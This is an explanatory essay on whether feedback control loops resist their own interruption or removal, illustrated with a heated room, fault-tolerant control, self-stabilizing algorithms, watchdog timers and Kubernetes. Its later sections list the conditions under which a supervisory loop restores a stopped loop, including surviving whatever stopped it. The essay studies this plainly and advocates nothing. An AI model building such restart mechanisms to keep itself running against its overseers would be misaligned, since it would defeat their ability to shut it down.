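# Whether a feedback control loop resists its own interruption or removal

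## What does a feedback loop do, and what is a disturbance to it?

A feedback loop uses a sensor, a controller and an actuator to reduce the gap between a measured quantity and its target. Thermostats, cruise control in cars and the sweating that cools a human body all work this way. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Of the controllers meant to hold a quantity steady, 97% used PID control, a standard design whose two most important ingredients appear below.

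A feedback loop that holds a room at 20 °C counteracts the cooling from an open window or a cold night. Someone might also interrupt the loop, leaving it in place so that it could resume, or remove it altogether. Whether the loop also resists either of these depends on what counts as a disturbance to it, and that depends on how the loop works.

### The parts of a loop

Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines feedback control as a process that measures a controlled variable, compares it with a reference and adjusts it towards that reference. In a heated room, the controlled system is the room and the controlled variable is the air temperature, which a thermometer (the sensor) measures. Somebody has chosen a reference value, or setpoint, of 20 °C. The error is the reference value minus the measured temperature, so it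 is positive when the room is too cold. The controller converts the error into a heating power, which the heater (the actuator) delivers.

Suppose somebody opens a window and the air cools to 19.9 °C. The thermometer reading drops, the error rises from zero to 0.1 K, the controller raises the heating power, and the room keeps cooling, but more slowly. The cycle then repeats with a new reading. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the deviation. If the correction had the opposite sign, the heater would cut its power as the room got colder, and the deviation would grow. This is positive feedback, which the textbook page *Types of Control Actions* illustrates with a live microphone in front of a loudspeaker.

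The error is the only information this controller receives about the room. An open window and a frosty night can produce the same error, and the heater then responds the same way. Engineers can add an instrument that measures the cause directly, such as an outdoor thermometer, and make the heating power depend on that reading too. Electropedia's entry *disturbance feedforward control* (2013) defines this as a separate kind of control.

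### A heated room in numbers

For example, a room might store 1 MJ of heat per kelvin and lose 100 W for each kelvin it is warmer than the outdoors, which is at 0 °C. At its target of 20 °C, the room loses 2,000 W. The heater can deliver from zero to 4,000 W, and the controller sets the heater's power to 2,000 W plus 900 W for each kelvin the room is below target. This is called proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error. The 2,000 W delivered when the error is zero is the controller's bias. According to the textbook chapter *PID Control*, engineers often set the bias at the middle of the actuator's range.

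The room warms or cools according to the balance of the heat flows:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = u - k\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + d$$

Here *T* is the room temperature, *C* is 1,000,000 J/K, *u* is the heater's power, *k* is 100 W/K and *T*<sub>out</sub> is the outdoor temperature. The last term, *d*, is the disturbance, which is any other flow of heat, in watts. It is positive if it warms the room and negative if it cools it.

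Building engineers use the same equation. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive controllers for heating and cooling, with an outside term that covers sunlight, body heat, appliances and possibly the model's own inaccuracies. In *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026), the outside term covers only sunlight. The example room is smaller than a real house, and its temperature changes faster. Without control, it completes about 63% of any temperature change in 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, while Dierking and colleagues take 8.96 hours as the average for more than 2,000 homes.

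Now let an open window take 500 W out of the room, so that *d* is −500 W. If the heater simply stays at 2,000 W, the room cools until the heat flowing in equals the heat flowing out:

$$2000 - 100\,T - 500 = 0, \qquad T = 15\ °\text{C}$$

With the loop running, the heater's power rises as the room cools, and the balance comes much sooner:

$$2000 + 900\,(20 - T) - 100\,T - 500 = 0, \qquad T = 19.5\ °\text{C}$$

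Opening the window lowers the temperature by 5 K without the loop and by 0.5 K with it. At 19.5 °C the heater delivers 2,450 W; 1,950 W escapes by the usual routes and 500 W through the window.

The factor of ten is one plus the ratio of the controller's gain (900 W per kelvin) to the room's heat loss (100 W per kelvin). In *Feedback control systems*, Boyd derives the same rule for a metal plate with an electric heater. In his example, 5 W of stray heat warms the plate by 5 °F when the heater's power is fixed, and by 0.45 °F when the controller cuts the power by 10 W for each degree above the target.

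### Removing the last half kelvin

The room stays half a kelvin too cold because the controller supplies more than 2,000 W only when there is an error. With the window open, the room needs 2,500 W to stay at 20 °C, but at that temperature the error is zero and the controller supplies only 2,000 W. A higher gain shrinks the error but doesn't eliminate it (1,900 W per kelvin would leave 0.25 K). In real equipment, where heaters and sensors respond with a lag, a high gain can also make the output oscillate. Åström and Murray simulate a process with such lags. As they raise the gain from 1 to 2 to 5, the remaining error falls from 50% of the requested change to 33% and then 17%, while the oscillation increases. At a gain of 8 the loop is unstable.

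The usual remedy is integral action, in which the controller also adds up past error and responds to the sum. Let the controller in the room add a further 900 W for each kelvin-hour of accumulated error, one kelvin-hour being a shortfall of one kelvin that lasts an hour:

$$u = 2000 + 900\,e + 900\int_0^t e\,d\tau$$

with *e* for the error and time in hours. When the window opens, the room now cools by at most 0.37 K, about half an hour later, and then warms again. After three hours it is within 0.03 K of the target. By the end the controller has accumulated 0.56 kelvin-hours, which is worth exactly 500 W. The error is back to zero, so the sum no longer changes, but it does not disappear either, and it keeps the heater at 2,500 W for as long as the window stays open.

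This works for any constant disturbance, not just this window. Suppose the room has settled, with the heater's power constant and some error left over. Then the sum of past error is still growing or shrinking, so the heater's power is changing, which contradicts the supposition. The error in a settled room must therefore be zero. Åström and Murray point out that the proof does not require the controlled system to be linear, or its properties to stay the same over time. It does require that a settled state exists, which a badly chosen controller can prevent. Boyd's *Integral action* uses the heated plate to show that too little integral action removes the error slowly, while too much causes oscillation or even instability.

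Early controllers had no integral term, so operators adjusted the bias by hand until the error went away. When engineers automated this adjustment, they called it "automatic reset".

### Authority

All of this assumes that the heater can deliver the power the controller commands. An actuator's authority is the largest correction it can deliver. Holding the room at 20 °C takes 2,000 of the heater's 4,000 W, so the heater can add up to 2,000 W to offset cold. It can offset at most 2,000 W of unwanted heat, by switching off. With integral action, the loop therefore holds its target against any constant disturbance between −2,000 and +2,000 W. The standard term for such an interval, within which a disturbance does not impair the working of the control system, is *range of the disturbance variable* (Electropedia, 2013).

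Outside that range, the heater cannot hold the room at its target temperature. If open doors and windows remove 3,000 W of heat, the heater runs at full power and the room settles at 10 °C. If sunlight adds 2,500 W, the heater is off and the room settles at 25 °C. Control Engineering's *Noise and disturbances in process control* describes the same problem in an air-conditioned room, which can get hotter in strong sun even though the thermostat is signaling for cooling.

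While the heater is stuck at its 4,000 W limit, a further 100 W of heat loss lowers the temperature by a full kelvin, just as it would with no controller. Åström and Murray describe the feedback loop as broken at the actuator's limit, because the actuator's output no longer depends on what the sensor measures. The controller keeps computing, however. In their simulation, a car with cruise control meets a slope so steep that even a fully open throttle gives only slightly more torque than the climb requires. The car recovers its speed slowly, and the integral term keeps growing while the car is below its set speed. The car regains that speed 20 seconds after reaching the hill, but the integral term still holds the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup, and most practical controllers need a way to stop the integral term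 from growing while the actuator is at its limit.

### Disturbances a controller can cancel exactly

A disturbance well within the heater's range can still leave an error if it changes over time in a way the controller wasn't designed to handle. If the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 K per hour, the heating must increase by 100 W per hour. The integral term grows only while there is an error, and growing at that rate takes a constant error of 0.11 K, which lasts as long as the cooling does. If the outdoor temperature instead rises and falls by 5 K over each day, the disturbance swings between +500 and −500 W, and the integral controller leaves a daily ripple of about 0.14 K in either direction. This is smaller than the half kelvin the proportional controller leaves, but it never dies away.

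*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) gives the general result for linear systems, known as the internal model principle. To keep regulating exactly even when the system's properties change slightly, a controller needs feedback of the regulated variable and, inside the loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbances and reference signals.

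A "model" here is only a subsystem that is driven by the error and can produce the signals in question by itself once the error is zero, as *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) describes it. The integral term fits this description for constant disturbances. At zero error it stays at whatever value it has reached, which is enough to cancel a constant 500 W. It holds no information about windows or where the 500 W went. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that integral action also needs no calibration, so nobody has to tell the controller how large the disturbance will be.

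A controller could cancel the daily swing exactly if it contained an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. According to the monograph *Physical AI* (2026), any sinusoidal signal requires a controller with an oscillating model at the same frequency. Real disturbances are seldom so regular. Sepulchre and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most real settings to require an exact internal copy of an outside signal, and they call integral action the clearest success of the theory.

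Feedback still reduces the error when the controller has no suitable model of the disturbance, as the proportional controller did with the window, because the principle concerns only exact cancellation. However, Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that feedback alone needs a high gain to make the error small.

Later versions of the theorem cover a much wider class of systems. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the assumptions behind these versions one by one and find one of them hard to motivate. In their account, disturbances come from the environment, a separate system that acts on the controlled system and receives nothing back. The controller and its connections stay the same throughout, so the theorem is about signals that enter an intact loop.

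### What counts as a disturbance

Electropedia's *disturbance variable* (2013) defines a disturbance as an undesired and mostly unpredictable input that acts on the system from outside. This definition is too broad, because the loop does not protect the room from every outside influence on the error. If somebody lowers the setpoint to 18 °C, the error changes at once, and the loop lets the room cool to the new target. If a faulty thermometer reads 1 K too low, the controller receives an error that does not match the room's actual temperature, and the proportional loop heats the room to 20.9 °C. A heater fixed at 2,000 W would have left it at 20 °C. Boyd lists this sensitivity to the sensor among the disadvantages of feedback.

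The loop opposes a narrower set of influences, called disturbances. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the controlled variable away from its reference value, and thereby affects the error, while the loop is running. The loop is running when the switch state *s* is 1, which means its output reaches the controlled system in full. Otherwise, *s* is 0.

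## What happens when the loop itself is switched off?

The switch state enters the room's equation as a factor in front of the heater's power:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = s\,u - k\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + d$$

When *s* is 1, this is the same equation as before. When *s* is 0, the heater adds no heat, whatever power the controller commands, and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature of 0 °C. It is 0.12 K cooler after a minute and 6 K cooler after an hour.

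### Why the loop does not counteract its own shutdown

A feedback loop counteracts a change only if three premises hold:

1. The change reaches the loop's error.
2. The control law is still running.
3. The actuator can offset the change.

An open window satisfies all of them: it raises the error, the controller responds, and the heater has 2,000 W to spare.

Shutdown changes *s*, but the controller's formula uses only the setpoint and the measured temperature. If somebody disconnects the heater and lights a 2,000 W stove at the same moment, the loop no longer controls the temperature, but every signal inside it stays the same. The room remains at 20 °C, the error remains at zero, and the controller keeps commanding 2,000 W.

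Without the stove the room cools, and the error still reflects this if the thermometer and controller work. But the heater is the loop's only means of warming the room, and when *s* = 0 the heater's output does not reach the room, so it cannot offset the cooling. A better controller would not help, because its command would also be multiplied by zero.

This argument assumes that the heater can only heat. If the controller also ran a motor that could close the switch, one of its commands could restore *s* to 1, but it would still need a rule for issuing that command. An ordinary heating loop has neither the motor nor the rule.

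### Cutting the loop at different points

What a controller does during a shutdown depends on where the loop is cut. If the controller loses power, it stops computing commands, and a heater that needs a command to run goes cold. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) makes energy part of the definition of a control system. A nail also holds an object in place against outside forces, but a control system draws on an energy source to do so.

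Some actuators instead stay where they were when the command disappeared. Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, describe both cases with one formula. Written for a single actuator, it is

$$u_f = \sigma\,u + (1-\sigma)\,\bar{u}$$

where *u* is the command, *u*<sub>f</sub> is what the actuator delivers, and *σ* runs from 1 for normal operation to 0 for a complete failure, like the switch state *s*. The remaining term, *ū*, is an output that the controller cannot influence. For a heater that goes cold, *ū* is zero. For a heater stuck at 2,000 W, *ū* is 2,000 W, and the room stays at 20 °C with no working loop. The difference shows only when somebody opens the window. The room then settles at 15 °C, as it would with any heater fixed at 2,000 W.

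#### The wire to the heater

If somebody cuts the wire between the controller and the heater, the controller still receives the temperature and computes a command. With integral action, the command rises from 2,000 W to the heater's limit of 4,000 W within 17 minutes. After an hour the room is at 14 °C and, if nothing limits the computed value, the command is 10,300 W. This is the same windup that happened to Åström and Murray's car on the steep hill, except that here the heater delivers no heat.

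Instrumentation.co.za's *Digital controllers* (2023) describes the same fault in a process plant. Somebody closes an isolating valve in the same pipe as the control valve and leaves the controller in automatic. The measured flow drops to zero, and the controller's output ramps to its maximum, which opens the control valve fully. When somebody reopens the isolating valve, fluid rushes through. The flow overshoots its setpoint, possibly by a very large amount, because the integral term cannot start to fall until the flow has passed the setpoint. In older pneumatic and analogue controllers, the air supply or supply voltage limited how far the integral could build up. In a digital controller, the integral is a number that can grow almost without limit unless the manufacturer prevents it.

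The heated room behaves similarly if somebody reconnects the wire after an hour. The heater runs at full power and the room returns to 20 °C after 44 minutes, but the error accumulated in the integral keeps the heater at full power for another 23 minutes. The temperature peaks at 23.4 °C. Instrumentation.co.za reports that most manufacturers freeze the integral when the output reaches a limit, which reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. In the room, freezing the integral reduces the overshoot from 3.4 K to 0.4 K.

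Cutting the controller's power for the same hour leaves the room just as cold, but the room recovers differently. If the controller restarts with its sum of past error at zero and has no windup protection, the room overshoots by 1.4 K. The sum grows only during the recovery, because the controller computes nothing while its power is off.

A controller's command can climb to its limit after somebody cuts the wire because the flow or temperature is still off its setpoint. Instrumentation.co.za writes that the integral term "never gives up trying to get rid of offset", and the offset is this error in the flow or temperature. The climbing command may look like resistance to the cut, but the controller would issue the same commands if the wire were intact and an equally cold room failed to warm for some other reason, and none of those commands repairs the wire.

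#### An interruption the controller does register

Many industrial controllers have a switch for interrupting the loop. In the design Åström and Murray present, the switch has an automatic and a manual position. In manual, an operator sets the actuator directly and the loop is open, although the controller keeps computing. If its output drifted from the operator's setting, the actuator would jump when somebody switched back to automatic.

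To prevent the jump, the controller includes a second feedback path. This path takes the difference between the output of a model of the actuator and the controller's own output, and feeds it into the integral. In manual mode the model receives the operator's setting, so the controller's output moves towards that setting. A loop can therefore receive a signal that depends on whether it has been interrupted without resisting the interruption.

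The same path limits windup in automatic mode because the model includes the actuator's limits. But the model is mathematical and takes no measurements from the real heater. If somebody cuts the wire, the model's output still rises with the command to 4,000 W. The path then stops the integral from running far beyond the limit, but the controller has no indication that the wire has been cut.

#### A frozen sensor and a changed setpoint

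A thermometer can also freeze at its last reading. The switch state is still 1, because the heater delivers whatever the controller commands, but there is no feedback. If the reading is stuck at 20 °C, the error stays at zero, and the heater stays at its current power even if an open window cools the room by 5 K.

If the thermometer sticks at 19.9 °C, the outcome is worse with integral action than without it. The proportional controller adds a constant 90 W for the apparent error of 0.1 K, and the room settles at 20.9 °C. The integral controller adds another 90 W every hour. After about 21 hours the heater is at full power, and the room is warming toward 40 °C. Verhaegen and colleagues class this as a total sensor fault, because the reading is no longer related to the measured quantity. In a partial fault, such as a constant offset or a scaled-down signal, a system could still extract useful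 information from the reading.

The loop keeps running when its setpoint is changed. If somebody turns the setpoint down to 5 °C, the proportional controller computes a negative power and the heater switches off. For the next 2.8 hours, the temperature follows exactly the same curve as it would with the heater disconnected. At 7.2 °C the heater comes on again, and the room settles at 6.5 °C.

### What a resumed loop corrects

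When somebody reconnects the heater after an hour, the loop removes the 6 K error that has built up. It would respond the same way to 6 K of cooling from open doors. A purely proportional controller has no memory, so its command depends only on the setpoint and the present reading.

An integral controller that kept computing during the hour does carry over its sum of past error, which has reached 3.2 kelvin-hours. But a room that was 3.2 K too cold for an hour with every wire in place would leave the same sum, because the sum depends only on the size and duration of the error, not on its cause.

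If the stove keeps the room at 20 °C for the whole hour that the heater is disconnected, there is no error to correct when somebody reconnects the heater. The controller then reduces the heater's power, because the stove and heater together would overheat the room. The interruption lasted as long as it did in the cold room, but the loop doesn't correct for it in either case. Its response also doesn't make another interruption shorter or less likely.

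### When only part of the heater is lost

Between 1 and 0, the switch state describes a weakened heater. Verhaegen and colleagues list causes of such partial losses, including hydraulic leaks and a fall in the supply voltage. At *s* = 0.5, the heater delivers half of whatever the controller commands. The proportional controller then settles where

$$0.5\,(2000 + 900\,e) = 100\,(20 - e), \qquad e = 1.8\ \text{K}$$

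A damaged heater with a fixed command of 2,000 W would deliver only 1,000 W and leave the room at 10 °C. Feedback therefore reduces the temperature drop caused by the damage from 10 K to 1.8 K. Integral action eliminates the drop by doubling the command to 4,000 W, so that the heater delivers the 2,000 W the room needs.

The room settles at the following temperatures when the outdoor temperature is 0 °C and there is no other disturbance:

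| Switch state *s* | Fixed command of 2,000 W | Proportional control | With integral action | Heater command with integral action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2,000 W |
| 0.75 | 15 °C | 19.4 °C | 20 °C | 2,667 W |
| 0.5 | 10 °C | 18.2 °C | 20 °C | 4,000 W |
| 0.25 | 5 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C | 4,000 W (limit) |
| 0 | 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C | 4,000 W (limit) |

At half power, the thermometer still reads 20 °C, but the integral controller's command is already at its maximum, so opening the window would cool the room to 15 °C. Below half power, the room cools even with the window shut.

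Engineers worry about this concealment because a fault can grow unnoticed until the loop can no longer compensate for it. Sconyers, Lee and colleagues demonstrated the concealment in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2013), using a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five target areas. They recorded the thrust commands from a normal run, then replayed them without feedback and with the left motor 20% weaker. The hovercraft missed its targets, and the fault was obvious by the second one. With feedback and the same weak motor, it reached all five. They note that the controller cannot distinguish such faults from disturbances.

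In the heated room, for example, an integral controller with a heater that delivers only half the commanded power settles at a reading of 20 °C and a command of 4,000 W. It would settle at the same values with an undamaged heater and 2,000 W of extra heat loss. The loop does not test which case it is in, but a person could do so by lowering the command by 100 W and measuring the heater's output, which would fall by 100 W if the heater is undamaged and by 50 W if it is damaged.

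A loop can compensate for damage to one of its own parts, restoring the temperature while the heater remains at half strength, but only if the weakened loop is still stable. Stability is easier to maintain in the room because it settles at some temperature even without control. Verhaegen and colleagues simulate a system that runs away from its target when left alone, as an upright broom does when nobody balances it. The controller tracks a moving target well until the actuator loses half its strength after 20 seconds, and then the loop becomes unstable. The equations of their example imply that the controller needs more than two thirds of the actuator's strength to keep the system stable.

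### Is removal just an extreme disturbance?

The loss of some or all of a heater's output can be written as a disturbance. The heater's contribution *su* equals *u* − (1 − *s*)*u*, so one can pretend that the heater is intact and that a disturbance of −(1 − *s*)*u* is taking heat away. When somebody disconnects a heater running at 2,000 W, *s* is 0 and the disturbance is −2,000 W. Losing the whole heater might therefore seem to be just a bigger disturbance of the same kind as losing half of it, which the loop can offset.

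But the intact loop can hold the room at 20 °C against a disturbance of −2,000 W by running the heater at its full 4,000 W. After the disconnection, it cannot. If the controller raises its command to 3,000 W, the supposed disturbance grows to −3,000 W, and at 4,000 W it is −4,000 W. The disturbance always cancels the command completely because it is the command with its sign reversed. Verhaegen and colleagues reject this way of modelling a total actuator fault when designing controllers because it makes the fault signal depend on the control action. They instead multiply the command by a factor, as the switch state does here.

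After a partial loss, the controller can therefore compensate, but the loop is weaker. At *s* = 0.5, half of every added watt still reaches the room, so the controller can make up for the loss by commanding more, as long as it stays within the heater's limit. Within that limit, the proportional loop reduces the effect of a disturbance by a factor of 1 + 9*s*. This factor is 10 when the loop is intact, 5.5 at half strength, and 1 at zero, where the loop no longer reduces the effect.

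Removal is thus the most extreme loss of control, and a feedback control loop does not resist its own interruption or removal. A severe disturbance can exceed the heater's authority, as the 3,000 W of heat loss did in the earlier example, but the heater still delivers 4,000 W and keeps the room warmer than it would otherwise be. With *s* at 0, the controller's command has no effect on the room, whether it is 4,000 W or nothing, even on a day when 100 W would be enough.

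The room's equation is also the same for interruption and removal. Unplugging the controller and throwing it away both set *s* to 0, so the room cools along the same curve either way. To restart the loop after an interruption, somebody has to flip a switch or reconnect a wire, while after a removal they have to install another controller.

### Robust to changes in the object, brittle to changes in the engine

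Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a more general version of this distinction. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations along the way. A heated room with its control loop fits this definition.

Flint uses *duality* for the degree to which such a system can be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object that it optimizes. Highly dualistic systems may be robust to changes in the object but brittle to changes in the engine. In the essay's example, a robot moving a vase may cope if somebody moves the vase or rearranges the surroundings, but many small changes to the robot itself, such as a cut wire, would leave it inert. In the heated room, the air is the object and the loop is the engine.

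The essay also distinguishes changes that destroy the robot from changes that give it a different target. Both can be physically tiny. Turning the thermostat down to 5 °C changes the target, and the room then converges on the new temperature as reliably as it did on the old one.

Flint gives trees as an example of a system without this division. A tree cut off at the base of its trunk can sprout a new trunk, and no separate part of the tree does the growing. So among systems that reliably reach a target, the ones that are brittle to damage are machines that concentrate the work in a few parts. Even their brittleness is a matter of degree, as the room with half a heater shows.

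### Programs that recover as long as they run

Computer science has a precise version of the same limit. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked whether a group of machines could recover from an arbitrary error in their stored data when each machine can read only its neighbours' states. He calls a system self-stabilizing if it is guaranteed to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever permitted move comes next at each step.

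His first solution arranges the machines in a ring. Each stores a number and compares it with its left neighbour's. One special machine may move when the two numbers are equal, by adding one to its own and returning to zero after the highest allowed value. Every other machine may move when the numbers differ, by copying its left neighbour's number. The system is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move. This permission travels round the ring and can be used, for example, to let only one computer at a time access a shared resource.

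Four machines in a ring each store a number from 0 to 3. If all four hold a 1, only the special machine may move. If a fault changes the numbers to 1, 3, 0 and 2, with the special machine first, three machines may move at once, which is illegitimate. If the second machine then moves, followed by the third, each copies the 1 on its left, and the numbers become 1, 1, 1 and 2. Only the fourth machine may now move, so the ring has recovered in two moves, without any machine having access to the state of the whole ring. A different order of moves could take longer, but the ring would still recover.

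If the third machine stops executing its program, the others continue until the numbers are, say, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Only the third machine may then move, and it never will. The ring has stopped, but the state is still legitimate by Dijkstra's criterion because exactly one machine has permission to move. As with the disconnected heater and the stove, the variable that the system corrects has an acceptable value.

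Dijkstra's guarantee does not cover a loop that is switched off. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) states the condition that a fault may corrupt the system's state in any way "as long as the program code stays intact". The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture notes, *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, add that the hardware must also keep its capabilities, and raise the possibility that a single flipped bit could make a machine stop running the algorithm.

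The notes also prove that a self-stabilizing algorithm can never finish, except in the trivial case where each machine has one output that is always correct. Suppose a machine could finish with some output. A fault could put another machine into that same finished state when a different output is required. Since a finished machine makes no further changes, the wrong output would stay forever. The program can therefore correct any error in the data only if it continues to run, but it does nothing to keep itself running.

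After a machine reboots, a self-stabilizing algorithm repairs whatever the reboot did to its data, much as the heating loop warms the room after somebody reconnects it. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025) counts a reboot as a transient fault, along with lost messages and corrupted memory. A machine that crashes and stays down is a different problem. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) distinguishes self-stabilization, which concerns recovery after the faults have ceased, from its own algorithms, which finish even though machines crash during the run.

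Some designers of real devices therefore add protection outside the algorithm. In *Self-Stabilizing Micro Controller for Large-Scale Sensor Networks* (2012), Boelmann, Weis and colleagues note that one corrupted processor register can leave a device stuck running meaningless code. They use a separate hardware timer, which is a simple supervisory loop, to restart it.

### If the loop and the room are one system

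One could object that the line between the loop and the room is arbitrary. Both are physical, and together they form one system with a temperature, a stored sum of past error and a switch position. On this view, "off" is just another state of that system, and a shutdown is a perturbation like any other.

Flint would accept most of this. *The ground of optimization* treats engine and object as one system, which may or may not divide into those two parts. But the essay adds that a system can be robust along some dimensions and fragile along others, and that the range of configurations from which it returns to its target is always limited. In the heated room, that range is wide for temperature and very narrow for the position of the switch. With the loop running, the room returns to 20 °C from 5 °C or 35 °C, but moving the switch by a centimetre takes the system outside the range.

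The equations show the same thing. Treating *s* as part of the state means that it needs an equation of its own, and for the simple room this is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 0$$

The switch stays where somebody last left it, whatever the temperature. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby would have called *s* a parameter of the system rather than one of its variables. From any starting temperature, the room goes to 20 °C if *s* is 1 and to 0 °C if *s* is 0. "Off" is a state of the combined system, but nothing in the system switches it back on.

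Power is a similar case. Every real system of this kind eventually runs down, so Flint suggests that one might assume an outside power source when analysing the system. The system's return to its target under that assumption does not show whether it would restore a lost supply.

The objector can still widen the system to include a resident who turns the heating back on when the room gets cold. Then *s* does depend on the temperature, and the combined system may well return to 20 °C after a shutdown. But the switch returns to 1 through a second feedback path that runs through the resident and isn't part of the heating loop.

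## When does a second loop counteract the shutdown of the first?

A resident who turns the heating back on restores *s* to 1, and a machine could do the same. A supervisory loop is one whose controlled variable is the running, health or presence of another loop, called its subordinate loop. In the heated room, the subordinate loop is the temperature controller with its thermometer and heater. The supervisory loop could be a small separate device that restarts the controller when it stops.

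### How the switch state becomes a controlled variable

The device needs evidence that the controller is running. Suppose the controller sends it a short signal every 10 seconds. Engineers call such a signal a heartbeat, and its absence tells the device that the controller has stopped. Let *m* be 1 if a heartbeat has arrived within the last 30 seconds and 0 if none has. Let *r*<sub>s</sub> be 1 when the controller should be running. The device then has an error of its own:

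$$e_s = r_s - m$$

When this error is 1, the device restarts the controller. The equation *ds/dt* = 0 no longer describes the switch, because *s* now depends on the device's error. A shutdown is now a disturbance to the device, but still not to the temperature controller.

For the second loop to counteract a shutdown of the first, five conditions must hold:

1. It senses *s*, or some consequence of *s*.
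2. Its reference value implies that the first loop should be running.
3. It can restart or replace the first loop.
4. It acts in time.
5. It survives whatever stopped the first loop.

Except for the timing condition, these are the three premises for counteracting a change, applied to the second loop. The first premise is split into two conditions, one for the sensor and one for the reference value.

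### A one-minute outage

Suppose the controller stops just after sending a heartbeat. The device misses the next three, at 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and declares a failure. Restarting the controller takes another 30 seconds, so the heater is off for 60 seconds altogether. The room loses 2,000 W during that time:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{2000\ \text{W} \times 60\ \text{s}}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{J/K}} = 0.12\ \text{K}$$

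If the controller stops just before a heartbeat is due, the outage lasts about 50 seconds and the room cools by 0.10 K. Without the device, the room would cool to 0 °C.

The device could react sooner if it restarted the controller after one missed heartbeat, but heartbeats also get lost for harmless reasons. Suppose one in a hundred goes missing at random. The controller sends 8,640 a day, so the device would restart a healthy controller about 86 times a day, and each restart would turn the heater off for 30 seconds. If the device waited for three misses in a row, these needless restarts would happen about three times a year.

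A person can also overcome the device by switching the controller off again whenever it has run for a minute. The heater is then on about half the time. Because the room responds slowly, the effect is nearly the same as running the heater at half strength, and the proportional loop settles near 18.2 °C.

### What happens when a condition is missing

If somebody cuts the wire between the controller and the heater, the controller keeps sending heartbeats. The device's error therefore stays at zero while *s* is 0, and the room gets cold. A current meter on the heater would reveal the cut. The thermometer would work less well. If the device triggers when the room is 1 K too cold, it takes 8.5 minutes to detect a shutdown. It also restarts a healthy proportional controller whenever draughts remove more than 1,000 W, and it detects nothing if somebody has lit the 2,000 W stove.

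A device that only records the controller's heartbeats has a measurement but no reference value. It would log exactly when the controller stopped but would not restart it, so the room would still cool.

Interruption and removal had the same effect on the room's temperature, but the device needs different means to counteract them. A restart command can restart a controller whose program has crashed, but not one that somebody has unscrewed and taken away. After a removal, the device would need a spare controller and a relay to connect the spare to the thermometer and heater.

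A minute's outage has little effect on the room because it cools slowly, but an upright broom falls much sooner. If a 1.5-metre broom is leaning by one degree when the loop that balances it stops, it hits the floor in under two seconds. A supervisory loop with the room's timing would restart the balancing loop after about a minute, too late to prevent the fall.

Finally, if the device and the controller draw power from the same socket, pulling the plug stops both. A battery would keep the device running, but the controller would have no power to respond to its restart command. The device would therefore also need a way to power the controller.

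### A watchdog timer, step by step

Many computer-controlled machines contain a supervisory loop called a watchdog timer. The hardware timer that Boelmann, Weis and colleagues use to restart stuck sensor devices is one. If the room's controller had one, it could work like this:

1. The timer counts down from 30 seconds.
2. The controller's program sets the count back to 30 every 10 seconds, which engineers call kicking the watchdog.
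3. If the program hangs, the kicks stop and the count reaches zero.
4. The timer sends a signal to the processor's reset input, and the processor starts its program again from the beginning.
5. The program resumes its kicks.

The watchdog timer's sensor is the input that receives kicks, its reference value is a count above zero, and its actuator is the reset line. Most watchdogs have much shorter intervals than this one, from ten milliseconds to about a minute.

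A kick to the watchdog timer shows only that some part of the program is still running. If a background routine kicks the timer automatically, the kicks can continue after the temperature calculation has stalled. Many designers therefore have the program test itself and kick the timer only if the tests pass. Some timers also treat a kick that comes too early as a fault.

A badly timed watchdog timer can keep the program from running. If the processor takes longer to start than the timer allows, the timer resets it before the program can send its first signal to the timer, and the cycle repeats forever. Designers avoid this by enabling the timer only after a delay.

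A watchdog counteracts a hung program by resetting the processor, but a reset doesn't replace a missing processor or restore its power. Not every watchdog restarts the machine. In industrial control, a timeout often triggers a circuit that turns off motors and heaters, because running them with a stalled controller is dangerous. Some designs turn them off first and reset the processor later if the fault persists.

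### Kubernetes and its levels

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on a group of computers, called a cluster. Its documentation page *Controllers* compares Kubernetes controllers to a thermostat. A controller moves the cluster's current state towards a setpoint, which Kubernetes calls the desired state.

In Kubernetes, a Pod is a running instance of a program. The program can be almost anything, including a user's own controller, which is a control loop.

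LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026) includes an exercise in which the user deletes a Pod, which here is one running copy of a web server. The user first creates a Deployment, a record that calls for three copies of the server. The Deployment controller then creates a second record, a ReplicaSet, which also calls for three. The ReplicaSet controller counts no Pods, so it creates three. When the user deletes one, the ReplicaSet controller counts two, an error of one, and creates another Pod that runs the same program under a new name.

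This controller responds to the number of Pods, not to the act of deletion. According to LearnKube, a controller that restarts after a crash lists everything again and works from the current state, without needing a record of what happened while it was down. It would therefore replace a Pod that somebody deleted during that time. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* states that the controller replaces Pods "deleted or terminated for any reason", so it replaces a Pod that a user deliberately deleted just as it replaces one lost to a computer failure.

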